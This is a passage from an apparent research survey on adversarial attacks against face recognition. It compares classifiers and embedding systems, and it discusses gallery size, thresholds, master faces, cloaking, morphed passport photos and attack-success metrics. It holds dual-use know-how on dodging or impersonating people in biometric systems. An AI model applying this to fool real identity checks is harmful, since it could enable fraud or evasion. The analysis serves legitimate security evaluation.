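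LOTS has no perturbation budget, so Rozsa and colleagues also measured how visible the changes were, using the perceptual adversarial similarity score, or PASS. A picture that has shifted by one pixel looks the same to a person, although almost all its pixel values differ. PASS therefore lines the altered image up with the original first, correcting for shift, rotation and perspective, and then computes their structural similarity in greyscale:

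PASS = SSIM( aligned x′, x )

A score of 1 means the pictures match perfectly after alignment. PASS compares them in greyscale, so it can miss a colour change that doesn't affect brightness.

These are the results for the six outsiders, with PASS averaged over the six:

| System under attack | What LOTS imitated | Success rate | Mean PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | victim's output | 98.4% | 0.983 |
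| Classifier | victim's template | 98.3% | 0.987 |
| Embedding system, Euclidean distance | victim's template | 100% | 0.990 |
| Embedding system, cosine similarity | victim's template | 100% | 0.992 |

The researchers report that the six attackers from inside the dataset could also reach all their targets on the embedding systems. The cosine version recognised ordinary faces better than the Euclidean one and was also the easiest to attack.

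The differences in PASS are small but highly significant in the researchers' tests (p < 0.00001). That p-value depends on the thousands of targets per attacker, and all the attempts started from only twelve hand-picked photographs. The choice of photograph mattered more than the choice of system. In the first classifier experiment, average PASS ranged from 0.961 for an actor with a very distinctive face to 0.993 for the easiest attacker. Still, each of the six outsiders needed a less visible change on both embedding systems than in either classifier experiment, so the ordering probably isn't due to just one or two faces.

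### What counted as success

To fool the classifier, the attack had to raise the victim's score above those of all 2,621 other people. The attack on an embedding system stopped as soon as the image passed the threshold for the victim's template, even if another template was closer.

An altered image that only just reached that threshold may often have been closer to someone else's template than to the victim's. With a false match rate of one in a thousand and 2,621 wrong templates, even an unaltered probe matches 2.6 wrong people on average. For the six inside attackers, the victim's template would also have had to be closer than the attacker's own. The experiment therefore tests 1:1 verification and doesn't show how often a nearest-neighbour search would have returned the victim.

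The difference in criteria could explain some or all of the difference in PASS. Even with the same network, matching one template can take a smaller turn than becoming that template's nearest neighbour, as the geometry of Ana's probe showed.

Each attacker failed to impersonate 41 to 45 people on the classifier, mostly the same people each time, but could impersonate everyone on the embedding systems. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the classifier has trouble recognising those people at all. A short weight vector or a low bias in the softmax layer would have this effect, and the averaged templates used by the embedding systems don't have this problem. If that explanation is right, the matching rule did contribute to the gap in success rates, but the classifier's resistance is undesirable because it would also fail to recognise the real people.

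Massoli and colleagues came closer to testing the nearest-neighbour rule with their gallery of 500 people. They also ran untargeted attacks, which counted any wrong name as a success, and 96.8% of these succeeded whether the limit on the change to each pixel value was 5, 7 or 10. Doubling the limit from 5 to 10 changed the success rate of the targeted attacks by less than one percentage point. A gallery of templates clearly doesn't stop a white-box attacker. But the researchers didn't run a matching attack on a classifier under the same limits, so we can't tell from their results which of the two is weaker.

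### An attack has to suit the rule it targets

A year after the LOTS paper, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, ran a cleaner comparison on photographs of objects. They took one network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes and changed only the final decision step. One version kept the softmax layer, and the other used Openmax, which stores the average vector of each class, much like a template, and compares new images with these averages so that it can also label an image "unknown".

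The researchers first used LOTS as one would against a classifier, aiming for a high score for the desired class and low scores for all the others. They tried 999 wrong classes for each of eight photographs. For each photograph, the attack reached at least 99.3% of the classes on the softmax version, but only between 64.5% and 91.0% on Openmax. When they aimed the same attack at the stored averages instead, success rose to between 97.2% and 100% on Openmax, compared with 96.9% to 100% on softmax, and the visibility scores no longer differed significantly (p = 0.741). A tester who ran only the first attack would have concluded that stored averages make a network more robust.

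Eight photographs and four unrecognisable patterns are too few to prove that the two rules are equally vulnerable, and Openmax is more complicated than a face gallery. But the experiment shows that two matching rules can appear to differ only because the attack is badly suited to one of them. The classifier attacks that Massoli and colleagues reused in 1:1 comparisons were also badly suited to that task.

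### More networks and more kinds of attacker

*FACESEC* covers a much wider range of conditions. Tong and colleagues varied the type of change to the image, the attacker's knowledge of the system, the attacker's goal, and whether each photograph gets its own alteration or a whole batch shares one. They built a classifier and an embedding system from each of five networks (VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace) and tested them under these conditions.

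To build the classifiers, the researchers added a layer with 100 outputs to the ready-made embedding networks and trained the resulting networks to recognise 100 people from a public dataset. Each person had 150 training photographs and one test photograph. For the embedding systems, they used the same ready-made networks unchanged, with one probe and one gallery photograph for each of 100 people from LFW. These systems did 1:1 verification at a false match rate of one in a thousand.

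The whole-image attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which is closely related to the basic iterative method. The other attacks added stickers, spectacle frames or a face mask to the image file. Fine detail doesn't print well on cloth, so the mask carried a coarse grid of 16 by 8 coloured cells.

Most of the results on attackers' knowledge concern classifiers. Attackers without full knowledge used substitute networks, called surrogates. Knowing the target's architecture usually helped far more than knowing its training data. Whole-image dodging against the VGGFace classifier succeeded 40% of the time when attackers knew neither, 51% when they knew the training data and 93% when they knew the architecture. One exception was the middle-sized ArcFace network, where the success rate was 90% with knowledge of the training data and 81% with knowledge of the architecture.

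These figures may overstate how much knowing the architecture alone helps an attacker, because the target classifiers all started from public pretrained networks. If the surrogates did too, an attacker who knew the architecture also had the target's starting weights. A test on embedding systems is more convincing. The researchers trained a second FaceNet on different photographs, and 94% of the whole-image attacks computed on it also fooled the original. Only about 50% carried over between ArcFace networks of different sizes, which share their training data.

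Attack success also depends on how the attacker uses surrogates. Whole-image attacks computed on one surrogate succeeded 35% of the time against the middle-sized ArcFace classifier. Combining four surrogates and adding momentum, which smooths the direction of successive steps, raised this to 90%. The same changes raised the success rate of sticker attacks by a few percentage points at most. A low success rate when the attacker has no knowledge of the target can therefore mean that the attack was weak.

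Tong and colleagues also retrained the five classifiers with DOA, a defence that adds adversarial rectangles to the training photographs. Earlier work had found that DOA greatly improved a VGG-based classifier's resistance to spectacle frames. The retrained VGGFace classifier still named more than 70% of people correctly when they wore stickers or spectacles, but it was very vulnerable to the mask. On FaceNet, DOA worked much better against the mask, whose success rate fell from 100% to 24%, than against spectacles and stickers. The mask still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five retrained classifiers. The researchers applied DOA only to classifiers, so their results don't show how it would affect an embedding system.

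### Stickers and whole-image changes give opposite answers

The claim that embedding systems are more vulnerable comes mainly from dodging attacks by an attacker who knows nothing about the target. Tong and colleagues give comparable figures for two of the networks. (Their two tables list stickers and spectacles in a different order, so a reader who copies the figures across by position will mix them up.)

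| Alteration | VGGFace classifier | VGGFace embedding system | FaceNet classifier | FaceNet embedding system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Spectacle frames | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |
| Whole image | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |

The embedding system looked weaker in all six comparisons that used accessories and stronger in both that altered the whole image. Each percentage is based on 100 photographs. Chance alone could produce a gap like 40% against 26% about one time in thirty, but could not plausibly produce one like 83% against 55%. The claim that embedding systems are more vulnerable is therefore at best true of some alterations.

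Attackers with full knowledge dodged the classifiers in 94% to 100% of attempts and the embedding systems in 98% to 100%. Because both kinds of system fail almost completely at these budgets, the success rates don't show which kind fails first as the budget grows.

Impersonation attacks with accessories mostly fail when the attacker lacks knowledge of the target. They succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on the classifiers and usually in less than 10% on the embedding systems. These figures don't support a strong claim about which type of system is more vulnerable to impersonation.

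The best evidence for the researchers' claim comes from shared alterations, where one pattern has to work on a whole batch of photographs. The attacker again has full knowledge of the system, and the attack repeatedly improves the pattern for the photograph on which it is currently least effective. With 20 photographs per batch, dodging succeeded more often on the embedding system than on the classifier in 18 of the 20 combinations of network and alteration. Shared stickers fooled the largest ArcFace classifier 0% of the time and its embedding counterpart 97% of the time.

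Two of the 20 combinations look odd. The success rate of whole-image changes against the FaceNet embedding system fell from 100% with one photograph to 2% with a batch of five, while it declined gradually for the other networks. For stickers against the middle-sized ArcFace embedding system, it fell from 100% with ten photographs to zero with twenty. An attack that got stuck or an error in the table seems a more likely cause of these drops than sudden robustness.

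### Why the gap may not belong to the embeddings

In *FACESEC*, dodging a classifier meant getting it to return somebody else's name, while dodging an embedding system only meant failing a 1:1 check. An accessory can cause a failed check just by covering part of the face, without making the image look like anybody else. This would fit the finding that accessories produced the large gaps and whole-image changes didn't. Tong and colleagues' tables don't include results for plain masks or blank stickers, which would show how much of the effect comes from covering the face.

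The classifiers were also trained on 150 photographs of each person, while each embedding system had only one in its gallery. The attack success rate is defined as 1 minus accuracy, so every ordinary mistake counts as a successful attack. For example, a system that fails to match two out of 100 unaltered pairs has a 2% attack success rate without any attack.

The attackers' surrogate networks also had different training data. Even the classifier attacker with "zero knowledge" trained on other photographs of the same 100 people, whereas the embedding attacker used networks trained on other datasets. That should have favoured attacks on the classifiers. But the classifier attacks were designed to change a label, and the embedding attacks were designed to move a vector. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (2020) compared these two aims on face networks and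 found that attacks on vectors carried over to other networks much better under the same limit. This difference in aim alone could make embedding systems look more vulnerable to an attacker without inside knowledge.

Success rates for stickers also vary widely between experiments. An appendix to *FACESEC* reports rates of only about 20% for most transferred sticker and spectacle attacks on embedding systems. Those tests used one surrogate at a time, which may partly explain why the rates are lower than 56% and 79%. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) tested transfer to other face verification networks, and in one comparison success with stickers and masks never exceeded 17%. The same paper found masks more effective for dodging than two whole-image attacks, which agrees with the embedding columns of the table above.

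A quick check on Tong and colleagues' own images could show whether the large gap comes from the threshold. The embedding systems' gallery held photographs of 100 people, and running each altered probe as a closed-set search over it would show how often the nearest neighbour was still the right person. If most of the successful sticker attacks left the nearest neighbour unchanged, the threshold would explain the gap.

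### What has changed since

Neither comparison seems to have been repeated on the networks of 2025 or 2026. Interest in the question has faded as classifiers have become less common. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on reconstructing faces from stored embeddings, describes modern face recognition as embedding-based in both research and deployment. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) applies LOTS, which Günther co-invented, to networks trained with AdaFace, a more recent method. It uses LOTS to explain which parts of two faces make them match, and it evaluates the quality of these explanations, not the robustness of different matching rules.

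The 2016 finding that cosine distance is easier to attack than Euclidean distance probably has little bearing on current systems either. It depended on vectors of unequal length, and most newer networks scale theirs to length 1. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) used both distances as attack objectives against a hardened ArcFace network. For the two strongest attacks, results with the two distances differed by less than two percentage points.

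The 2016 and 2021 success rates are best read as results for the particular networks tested. The question about the matching rule is still open. It matters in practice because an operator can add a threshold or change how templates are made without retraining the network.

### An experiment that would isolate the matching rule

A controlled comparison would keep one trained network fixed and change only what happens to its embeddings. It would enrol people whom the network never saw in training, say 1,000 of them, with the same enrolment photographs for every system. Two choices then define four systems:

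| | Averaged templates | Softmax weights trained on the same photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score always wins | nearest-neighbour search | ordinary classifier |
| Highest score wins only above a threshold | open-set search | classifier that can answer "nobody" |

Comparing the columns shows whether the source of the stored vectors matters, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the threshold. The researchers would set each system's threshold separately so that both have the same FPIR on unaltered photographs of people who aren't enrolled, and would report FNIR alongside FPIR. A 1:1 test on the same probes would allow comparison with the older studies.

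Part of the outcome for the rows can be deduced without running the experiment. If a system returns only one name, adding a threshold can never make dodging harder, because an image that makes someone else rank first still succeeds, and an image that scores too low now succeeds too. A threshold can also never make impersonation easier, because the target must still rank first and must now also score high enough. The experiment would measure how large these effects are.

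The attack needs a separate objective for each system, as the Openmax results showed, but the budget, number of steps and random starts should be the same for all four. The researchers should then run every altered image through all four systems and keep the smallest change that worked for each system and photograph, whichever attack produced it. This takes little compute because an altered image has the same embedding in all four systems. It also stops a poorly fitted attack from making one rule look stronger than it is.

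The comparison should count only photographs that all four systems handle correctly before the attack. The main result should compare the smallest successful change to each photograph across systems, because attack success rates all end up close to 100% under a single large limit on the change. Dodging and impersonation need separate results, as do enrolled and unenrolled attackers. Tests of stickers and masks should include plain versions that cover the same area.

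Statistics should treat each person as the unit, because ten thousand attempts from twelve photographs still sample only twelve faces. With 100 people, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 people the margin is about 3 points.

The researchers can check their attack code by adding one more system, a softmax layer without biases whose weights are the averaged templates, scaled to length 1. This layer must make exactly the same decisions as the nearest-neighbour search, so if an attack appears to succeed more often on one of them, the attack code is at fault. Once the code passes this check, the researchers would need to repeat the whole procedure on several current networks, because one network could have an unusual arrangement of faces.

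## How do gallery size, the threshold and the enrolled images change the result?

The operator of a face recognition system decides how many people to enrol, where to set the threshold, how many candidates to show and which photographs to store. Changing any of these can make a failed attack succeed, and the same change can help or hinder an attack depending on the attacker's goal.

### Four goals in one search

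Suppose the office with three enrolled people grows into a company with thousands, and its cameras compare every face with the whole gallery. An outsider might want the system to identify them as a particular employee, or as any employee.

A banned visitor whose photograph is in the gallery wants to avoid being identified. If the system raises an alarm for every score above the threshold, the visitor must keep the score against their own template below that threshold. If a guard instead looks through the k best candidates, at least k other people in the gallery must score higher than the visitor's own template.

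| Goal | More people enrolled | Higher threshold | Longer candidate list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one chosen person | harder, or no change | harder | easier |
| Match anyone | easier | harder | no change |
| Keep own score below the threshold | no change | easier | no change |
| Keep own record off the list | easier | easier, if the list has one | harder |

An outsider who wants to be identified as a specific employee needs that employee's template to be the closest match in the gallery. If the adversarial image barely reaches the threshold for the target, several other people's templates may match it better, and a larger gallery makes this more likely. An attack like SGADV keeps reducing the distance to the target's template after the score has crossed the threshold, so the target can rank first, and gallery size then hardly matters. If the outsider only needs to match any employee, each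 new employee enrolled is another possible match.

If the attacker is enrolled too, the image they submit must also match the victim's template more closely than it matches their own, as Ana's had to when she wanted the search to return Marek. This matters less when the system returns two or more names, because the victim's name can then appear alongside the attacker's.

### How false matches grow with the gallery

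Take a visitor who isn't enrolled, and search for them in a gallery of N people with one template each. Each comparison produces a false match with probability FMR, so it correctly rejects the visitor with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them reject the visitor with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The search therefore returns somebody with probability

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

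With an FMR of 0.00001, or one in 100,000, this gives:

| People enrolled | Average false matches per search | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |

To keep FPIR at 1% with 100,000 people in the gallery, the operator would need an FMR of about one in ten million, which requires a higher threshold. Adding people to the gallery therefore helps banned visitors stay below the threshold only indirectly, when the operator raises it to limit false alarms.

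The comparisons in a real search aren't independent, because they all share one probe and some faces resemble many others. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) explains that biometrics researchers call people who easily match others "wolves" and people whom others easily match "lambs". If 1% of visitors are wolves who each match one enrolled person in 1,000, and the other 99% match nobody, the average FMR is still one in 100,000. But with a gallery of 100,000 people, the wolves set off a false alarm almost every time and nobody else ever does, so FPIR is 1% instead of the 63% the formula gives. The formula also doesn't show that all the false alarms fall on the same few people.

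The formula can also underestimate false matches, because people of the same sex, age and ethnic background tend to score higher against each other. A gallery full of people like the visitor therefore produces more false matches than you would expect from an FMR averaged over everybody. For this reason, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, build each test gallery from the same demographic group as the probe. They point out that in documented false arrests, the wrongly identified person has consistently belonged to the same group as the person in the probe.

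Even without independence, FPIR can't exceed N × FMR, provided that testers measured FMR on the same kinds of people. But this limit covers only ordinary visitors, because an attacker chooses the probe. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, write ρ for the share of the population that an attacker's images match. If the enrolled people are a random sample of that population, the chance of matching at least one of them is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N. This formula resembles the earlier one, but ρ depends on the chosen images and can be far larger than FMR. An image that matches one person in 1,000 has a 63% chance of matching somebody in a gallery of 1,000, however low the system's FMR is.

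An attacker who knows the gallery can aim at the template closest to their own face, which leaves less similarity to gain. For the networks that Terhörst and colleagues studied, false match rates of one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.22, 0.30 and 0.37. A gallery of 100 strangers therefore contains, on average, one person who already scores at least 0.22 against the attacker.

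Suppose the threshold is 0.37 and Emil, who isn't enrolled, wants to match someone in the gallery. If he picks a victim whose template has a similarity of 0 to his probe, he has to turn the probe's embedding by 21.9°. If he can choose the closest of 100 people, he typically has to turn it by about 9.3°, and with 1,000 people by about 4.2°. In a gallery of 10,000, he matches one person on average without altering anything.

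A larger gallery also helps Ana stay off a candidate list. Suppose she scores 0.70 against her own template and a guard looks at the top ten candidates, with no threshold. She has to lower her score until ten strangers outrank her. With 1,000 people enrolled, ten strangers are 1% of the gallery, so her score must fall to about 0.22, which requires turning her embedding by 31.8°. The required turn falls to 26.7° with 10,000 people and 22.5° with 100,000. These estimates assume that her altered probe scores against strangers as an ordinary photograph would. An attack that moves the probe towards a crowded part of the embedding space could succeed with a smaller turn.

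Hardly any experiments test these predictions under attack. Massoli and colleagues attacked a gallery of 500 people, and Rozsa and colleagues used templates of 2,622 people, but neither group varied the gallery size. Paik and Hwang calculate the risk to a 1:N search from 1:1 results without running searches. Bhatta and colleagues run open-set searches, but with ordinary or degraded photographs. A tester could fill this gap with little effort by saving the embeddings of a fixed set of altered images and searching them against a gallery that grows from 100 people to a million.

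### One photograph, an average or the best of several

Many systems store more than one photograph of each person. Bhatta and colleagues cite a NIST evaluation with 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, or about two each. A system can either average a person's embeddings into one template or compare the probe with every photograph and keep the best score.

Averaging several photographs of a person cancels some of the differences between them, such as lighting and expression, so a genuine probe scores higher. Suppose the company has four photographs of Ana, and each pair of their unit-length embeddings has a cosine similarity of 0.60. The average of the four embeddings has length √((1 + 3 × 0.60)/4) ≈ 0.837, and the software rescales it to length 1. If Ana's new photograph scores 0.70 against each of the four, it scores 0.70/0.837 ≈ 0.84 against the averaged template.

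The threshold is again 0.40. The middle column shows how far Ana must turn her probe to stop matching. The last column is about Emil, who has one of her photographs and makes an image that scores exactly 0.40 against it. The rest of his image's embedding is unrelated to her other photographs.

| What the system stores | Turn Ana needs to dodge | Score of Emil's image |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 20.9° | 0.40 if it's the one he has, otherwise 0.24 |
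| Average of four | 33.2° | 0.33 |
| All four, best score counts | 28.2° | 0.40 |

With the best-score rule, impersonating Ana requires matching only one of her photographs, while dodging requires matching none of them. Averaging makes dodging even harder and also rejects Emil's image. But Emil can match the average too by raising his score against the known photograph from 0.40 to about 0.48, which is easy for an attack that continues past the threshold.

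The comparison is slightly unfair because the best-score rule gives strangers more chances to match. In a gallery of 10,000 people with four photographs each and an FMR of one in 100,000, FPIR would be 33% if all 40,000 comparisons were independent. Photographs of one person resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. The operator would still have to raise the threshold to restore the FPIR of a gallery with one photograph per person, which would make dodging easier again. A proper test would set each system's threshold to give the same FPIR.

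Averaging doesn't protect against someone who knows the template. The LOTS attack of Rozsa and colleagues reached every averaged template it targeted, and they point out that an attacker could build a similar average from the victim's photographs on the internet. In *IdDecoder* (Le and Carlsson, 2023), the attacker starts from the victim's embedding, which may have leaked from a database, and generates a face that matches it but looks like someone else. To avoid subjective human judgements about whether the two faces look different, Le and Carlsson require the new face to match the victim at the threshold of the system under attack but fail to match on a second network.

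Bhatta and colleagues use the extra photographs in another way, to check whether the top-ranked person is the one in the probe. That person's other photographs should also rank near the top if the match is correct, but further down if it is due to a chance similarity, such as a beard or the lighting. The researchers enrolled two photographs of each person and ran every search twice, with and without the right person in the gallery. When the top-ranked person's other photograph ranked second, that person was the right one about 85% of the time.

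This check might catch an altered image that copies one photograph too closely. An image near the centre of the victim's photographs would bring them all to the top of the list, so it would probably pass. Nobody seems to have tested the check against either attack.

### Can one face match thousands of people?

An attacker who doesn't know who is enrolled could look for a single face that matches as many people as possible. Researchers call this a master face. The idea came from fingerprint recognition, where the small sensors on phones read only part of a finger.

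*Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that master faces exist because networks spread people unevenly through the embedding space. A face in the middle of a crowded region may match many of its neighbours. To find a master face, the researchers generate candidate faces with an image generator, score them against a face database and repeatedly refine the best ones.

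*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) contains the strongest early claims. The researchers used one photograph of each of the 5,749 people in LFW and three networks: FaceNet, SphereFace and Dlib. The thresholds for FaceNet and SphereFace allowed about one false match in 1,000, and Dlib used its recommended threshold. In some cases a single face matched more than 20% of the people, and nine faces together matched between 40% and 60%. But the researchers chose the nine faces using the same people they then counted matches on. According to Terhörst and colleagues, when the researchers tested on people left out of the search, one face matched between 17% and 22% of them.

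A master face can match a fifth of the population even in a system with a low FMR, where an ordinary face matches one person in 1,000, because the people it matches need only be slightly similar to each other. Terhörst and colleagues object that if many people sit close to one point, they might already match each other, but the geometry doesn't require this. With a threshold of 0.40, a face can match at most six people whose templates are completely unrelated, because the squares of its cosine similarities to them can't add up to more than 1. To match a thousand people, it needs a group whose average similarity to each other is at least about 0.16, which is still far below the 0.40 at which they would match each other.

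Terhörst and colleagues tested whether modern networks contain such groups by trying both research teams' published master faces on six newer networks, including ArcFace and MagFace, with three datasets. At an FMR of one in 1,000, the master faces matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people. They concluded that the attack was about as effective as presenting a random stranger's face.

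This retest used stronger networks and also tested master faces that nobody had optimised for them. It shows that the old faces don't transfer to the new networks, though Shmelkin and colleagues had never claimed they would, as Terhörst and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't rule out making new master faces for the new networks. The original group's follow-up, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), generated faces for more recent networks and added a more racially diverse dataset.

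Terhörst and colleagues also argue that the threat should shrink as networks improve. They calculated what share of people a single face could match if the network separated everybody perfectly, and found that this share falls quickly as embeddings get longer. However, they solved the problem only for embeddings of three to ten numbers and extrapolated to 128 and 512. They advise readers to trust only the rough magnitude. Assuming perfect separation also rules out the crowded regions that master faces depend on.

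Paik and Hwang reopened the dispute in 2026. Their attacker knows that the target system relies on a commercial face comparison service and buys access to the same service. The attacker uses the similarity scores between their own photographs to work out how the service arranges faces in its embedding space, up to a rotation of the whole space. The attacker then looks for a small set of points such that as many people as possible lie close to at least one of them, and generates a face for each point.

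The researchers tested sets of 5, 10 and 30 faces against open networks and Amazon's Rekognition service, on which they spent about $100. They worked with public datasets and didn't attack any system in use. These are some of the results on LFW, where the percentages are the share of target photographs that at least one face in the set matched:

| System | Faces tried | FMR | Random faces | Master faces |
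|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.52% | 2.74% |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09% | 12.13% |
| ElasticFace | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.076% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.49% | 1.37% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.92% | 5.22% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.046% |

The largest improvement, 9.5 times, comes from the third row. LFW has only about 13,000 photographs, so 0.076% is at most ten of them. The results at less strict thresholds are based on many more matches and still show an improvement of about two to five times, so the effect is probably real even if the 9.5 figure is imprecise.

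Their control experiment partly supports the sceptics. When the researchers made five master faces on a different network, without using the service's scores, the faces matched 0.43% of LFW photographs on Amazon's service at an FMR of one in 1,000. Random faces did slightly better. On a second dataset, faces made the same way matched at about twice the rate of random faces. At an FMR of one in 10,000 on that dataset, they matched 0.189%, compared with 0.158% for faces made for Amazon's service. Using the service's scores usually helps, but by varying amounts.

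The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Older master faces have little effect on new networks, and master faces made for a new network match more people than random faces do, but only by a modest factor. In these results, no single face comes near matching 20% of people on a modern system. Master faces pose little threat to a 1:1 check with a strict threshold and a limit on attempts.

Master faces are a more serious threat when the gallery is large. For the Amazon-based system with 1,000 enrolled people and a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100,000, Paik and Hwang's formula gives five random faces about a 7% chance of matching somebody. Five master faces have about a 37% chance. The calculation assumes independence and relies on a handful of matched photographs, so it needs checking with real searches. An operator who found the 7% chance from random faces unacceptable would choose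 a stricter threshold than any that Paik and Hwang tested.

### Cloaking the enrolled photographs

So far the attacker has altered the probe. People who want to avoid recognition may be unable to do that, because a stranger or a security camera takes the picture. But if a company builds its gallery from photographs on the web, people can alter their own photographs before posting them. This is called cloaking, and the two best-known tools for it are Fawkes, first released in July 2020, and LowKey, from January 2021.

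Both tools make small changes to a photograph that move its embedding away from the person's real one. They compute the changes on surrogate networks. The developers measure success by how often a system built from cloaked photographs misidentifies the person in new, unaltered ones. The Fawkes developers considered a company that adds a classification layer to a network and trains it on the collected photographs, so the result is a classifier system.

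Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this kind of test leaves out time. Once a company has copied a cloaked photograph, the person can't change it any more, but the company can keep trying new networks on it. A cloak therefore has to work against every network that anyone develops for as long as the person's face stays recognisable. If newer cloaks work against its networks, the company can use older photographs instead of recent ones. By contrast, someone who alters a probe has the advantage over the operator, who has to choose a defence first, because the attacker can then adapt to it.

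The researchers tested both tools on about 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person cloaked the 70% of their photographs that were in the gallery and left the other 30% unaltered as probes. The system applied the nearest-neighbour rule to individual photographs. The "protection rate" was the share of probes that got a wrong name, averaged over 20 people.

Switching to another network was enough to defeat each tool. Fawkes didn't work against MagFace, published in March 2021, and LowKey didn't work against a version of OpenAI's CLIP network that the researchers had adapted to faces. The dates support the argument about time less well than the researchers suggest, because CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, and MagFace came out a month before the version of Fawkes that they mostly used. So the experiments show that a cloak can fail on a network its developers didn't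 plan for, whether or not that network is newer. The argument still holds, since the company can choose the network after it has the photographs.

A company that doesn't want to wait can train its system to resist the cloaking tools, because both are public. The researchers cloaked photographs of half the celebrities and trained a network to recognise people whether or not their photographs were cloaked. The resulting system identified people with high accuracy whichever tool was used, and it did no worse on ordinary photographs. The researchers could also detect cloaked photographs almost perfectly, which would let a company set them aside.

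Gallery size and the matching rule also affect these results. The test was a closed-set search, so a cloak succeeded only when somebody else's photograph was closer to the probe than all of the person's own. Protection could be higher in a gallery of millions, which contains more lookalikes than one of 530 people, or in an open-set system, which might return nobody. But everyone in the test cloaked every photograph. With a nearest-neighbour rule, a single uncloaked picture, perhaps one posted by a friend, can be enough to identify someone. That picture would have less influence if the system averaged it with the cloaked ones into a single template.

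Attackers can also tamper with the photographs used to train the network. *FoggySight* (2020), a paper on protecting photographs from face search services, describes an attack by Chen and colleagues that altered a small number of training images. The network learned to associate a particular pair of glasses with one chosen person, so someone else could impersonate that person by wearing them. Replacing the gallery wouldn't remove this weakness, because it's in the network.

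### Morphed enrolment photographs

A morph is a blend of two or more people's faces. If Ana applies for a passport with a morph of herself and Marek, and the office accepts it, both may be able to travel on that passport. Nguyen and colleagues note that attackers commonly use morphs against automated border control, and that a good morph may also fool a human inspector. Unlike a master face, a morph needs photographs of the people who will use it.

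Ana's and Marek's templates had a similarity of only 0.05, but a vector halfway between them has a similarity of about 0.72 with each, far above a threshold of 0.40. The attackers present their own unaltered faces at the border, so a test that alters only probes would miss this attack.

Ordinary attack success rates don't suit morphs, because one stored image has to match several people. Researchers often use the mated morph presentation match rate instead, which is the share of morphs that match every person who contributed to them. At a threshold of 0.40, a morph that scores 0.90 against Ana and 0.35 against Marek counts as a failed attack, because only Ana could use a passport containing it.

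## Which measurements reveal weaknesses that accuracy hides?

Two testers can attack the same network with the same images and still report very different attack success rates (ASRs), because the rate depends on the match threshold, the perturbation budget and which pairs of photographs the tester counts. Other measures avoid some of these choices, but each can hide something else.

### The same scores at two thresholds

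In a 1:1 comparison, let s′ be a pair's similarity score after the attack and τ the threshold. Then

dodging ASR = share of same-person pairs with s′ < τ

impersonation ASR = share of different-person pairs with s′ ≥ τ

These are the FNMR and the FMR under attack. *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019), a paper on generating adversarial faces, defines them this way and sets τ so that ordinary photographs give an FMR of 0.1%. A tester should set τ using ordinary photographs and keep it fixed, because recalculating it from attacked ones could hide part of the attack's effect.

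Suppose an attacker alters ten photographs, each to match a different stranger. The scores are invented.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| After | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

At a threshold of 0.25, nine of the ten altered photographs match, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. At 0.40, only pairs 6 and 8 match, so the ASR is 20%. For dodging, raising the threshold increases the ASR.

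Commercial services show differences just as large. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic faces on Amazon's face comparison service. More than 93% of impersonations succeeded at the default threshold of 0.80, but at most 13.7% of pairs scored above 0.99. A low ASR at a strict threshold can also mean the attack was weak. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) reports that a baseline attack succeeded at most 0.60% of the time at a threshold of 99, while an improved attack reached 63.5%.

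The threshold can also change how two attacks compare. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* tests software that replaces faces with synthetic ones. The researchers altered photographs before the software processed them and counted how often the output still matched the original person. When they computed the alterations on the software's own face network, the average match rate was 20.1% at an FMR of one in 1,000 and 7.3% at one in 100,000. With a different network, CosFace, the rates were 8.5% and 1.4%. The first attack therefore looks 2.4 times as effective as the second at the looser threshold and about five times as effective at the stricter one.

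### Pairs that were already wrong

Like the ASR in *FACESEC*, an ASR over all pairs includes the system's ordinary mistakes. The alternative is to count only the pairs it gets right beforehand:

conditional ASR = pairs right before the attack and wrong after it / pairs right before the attack

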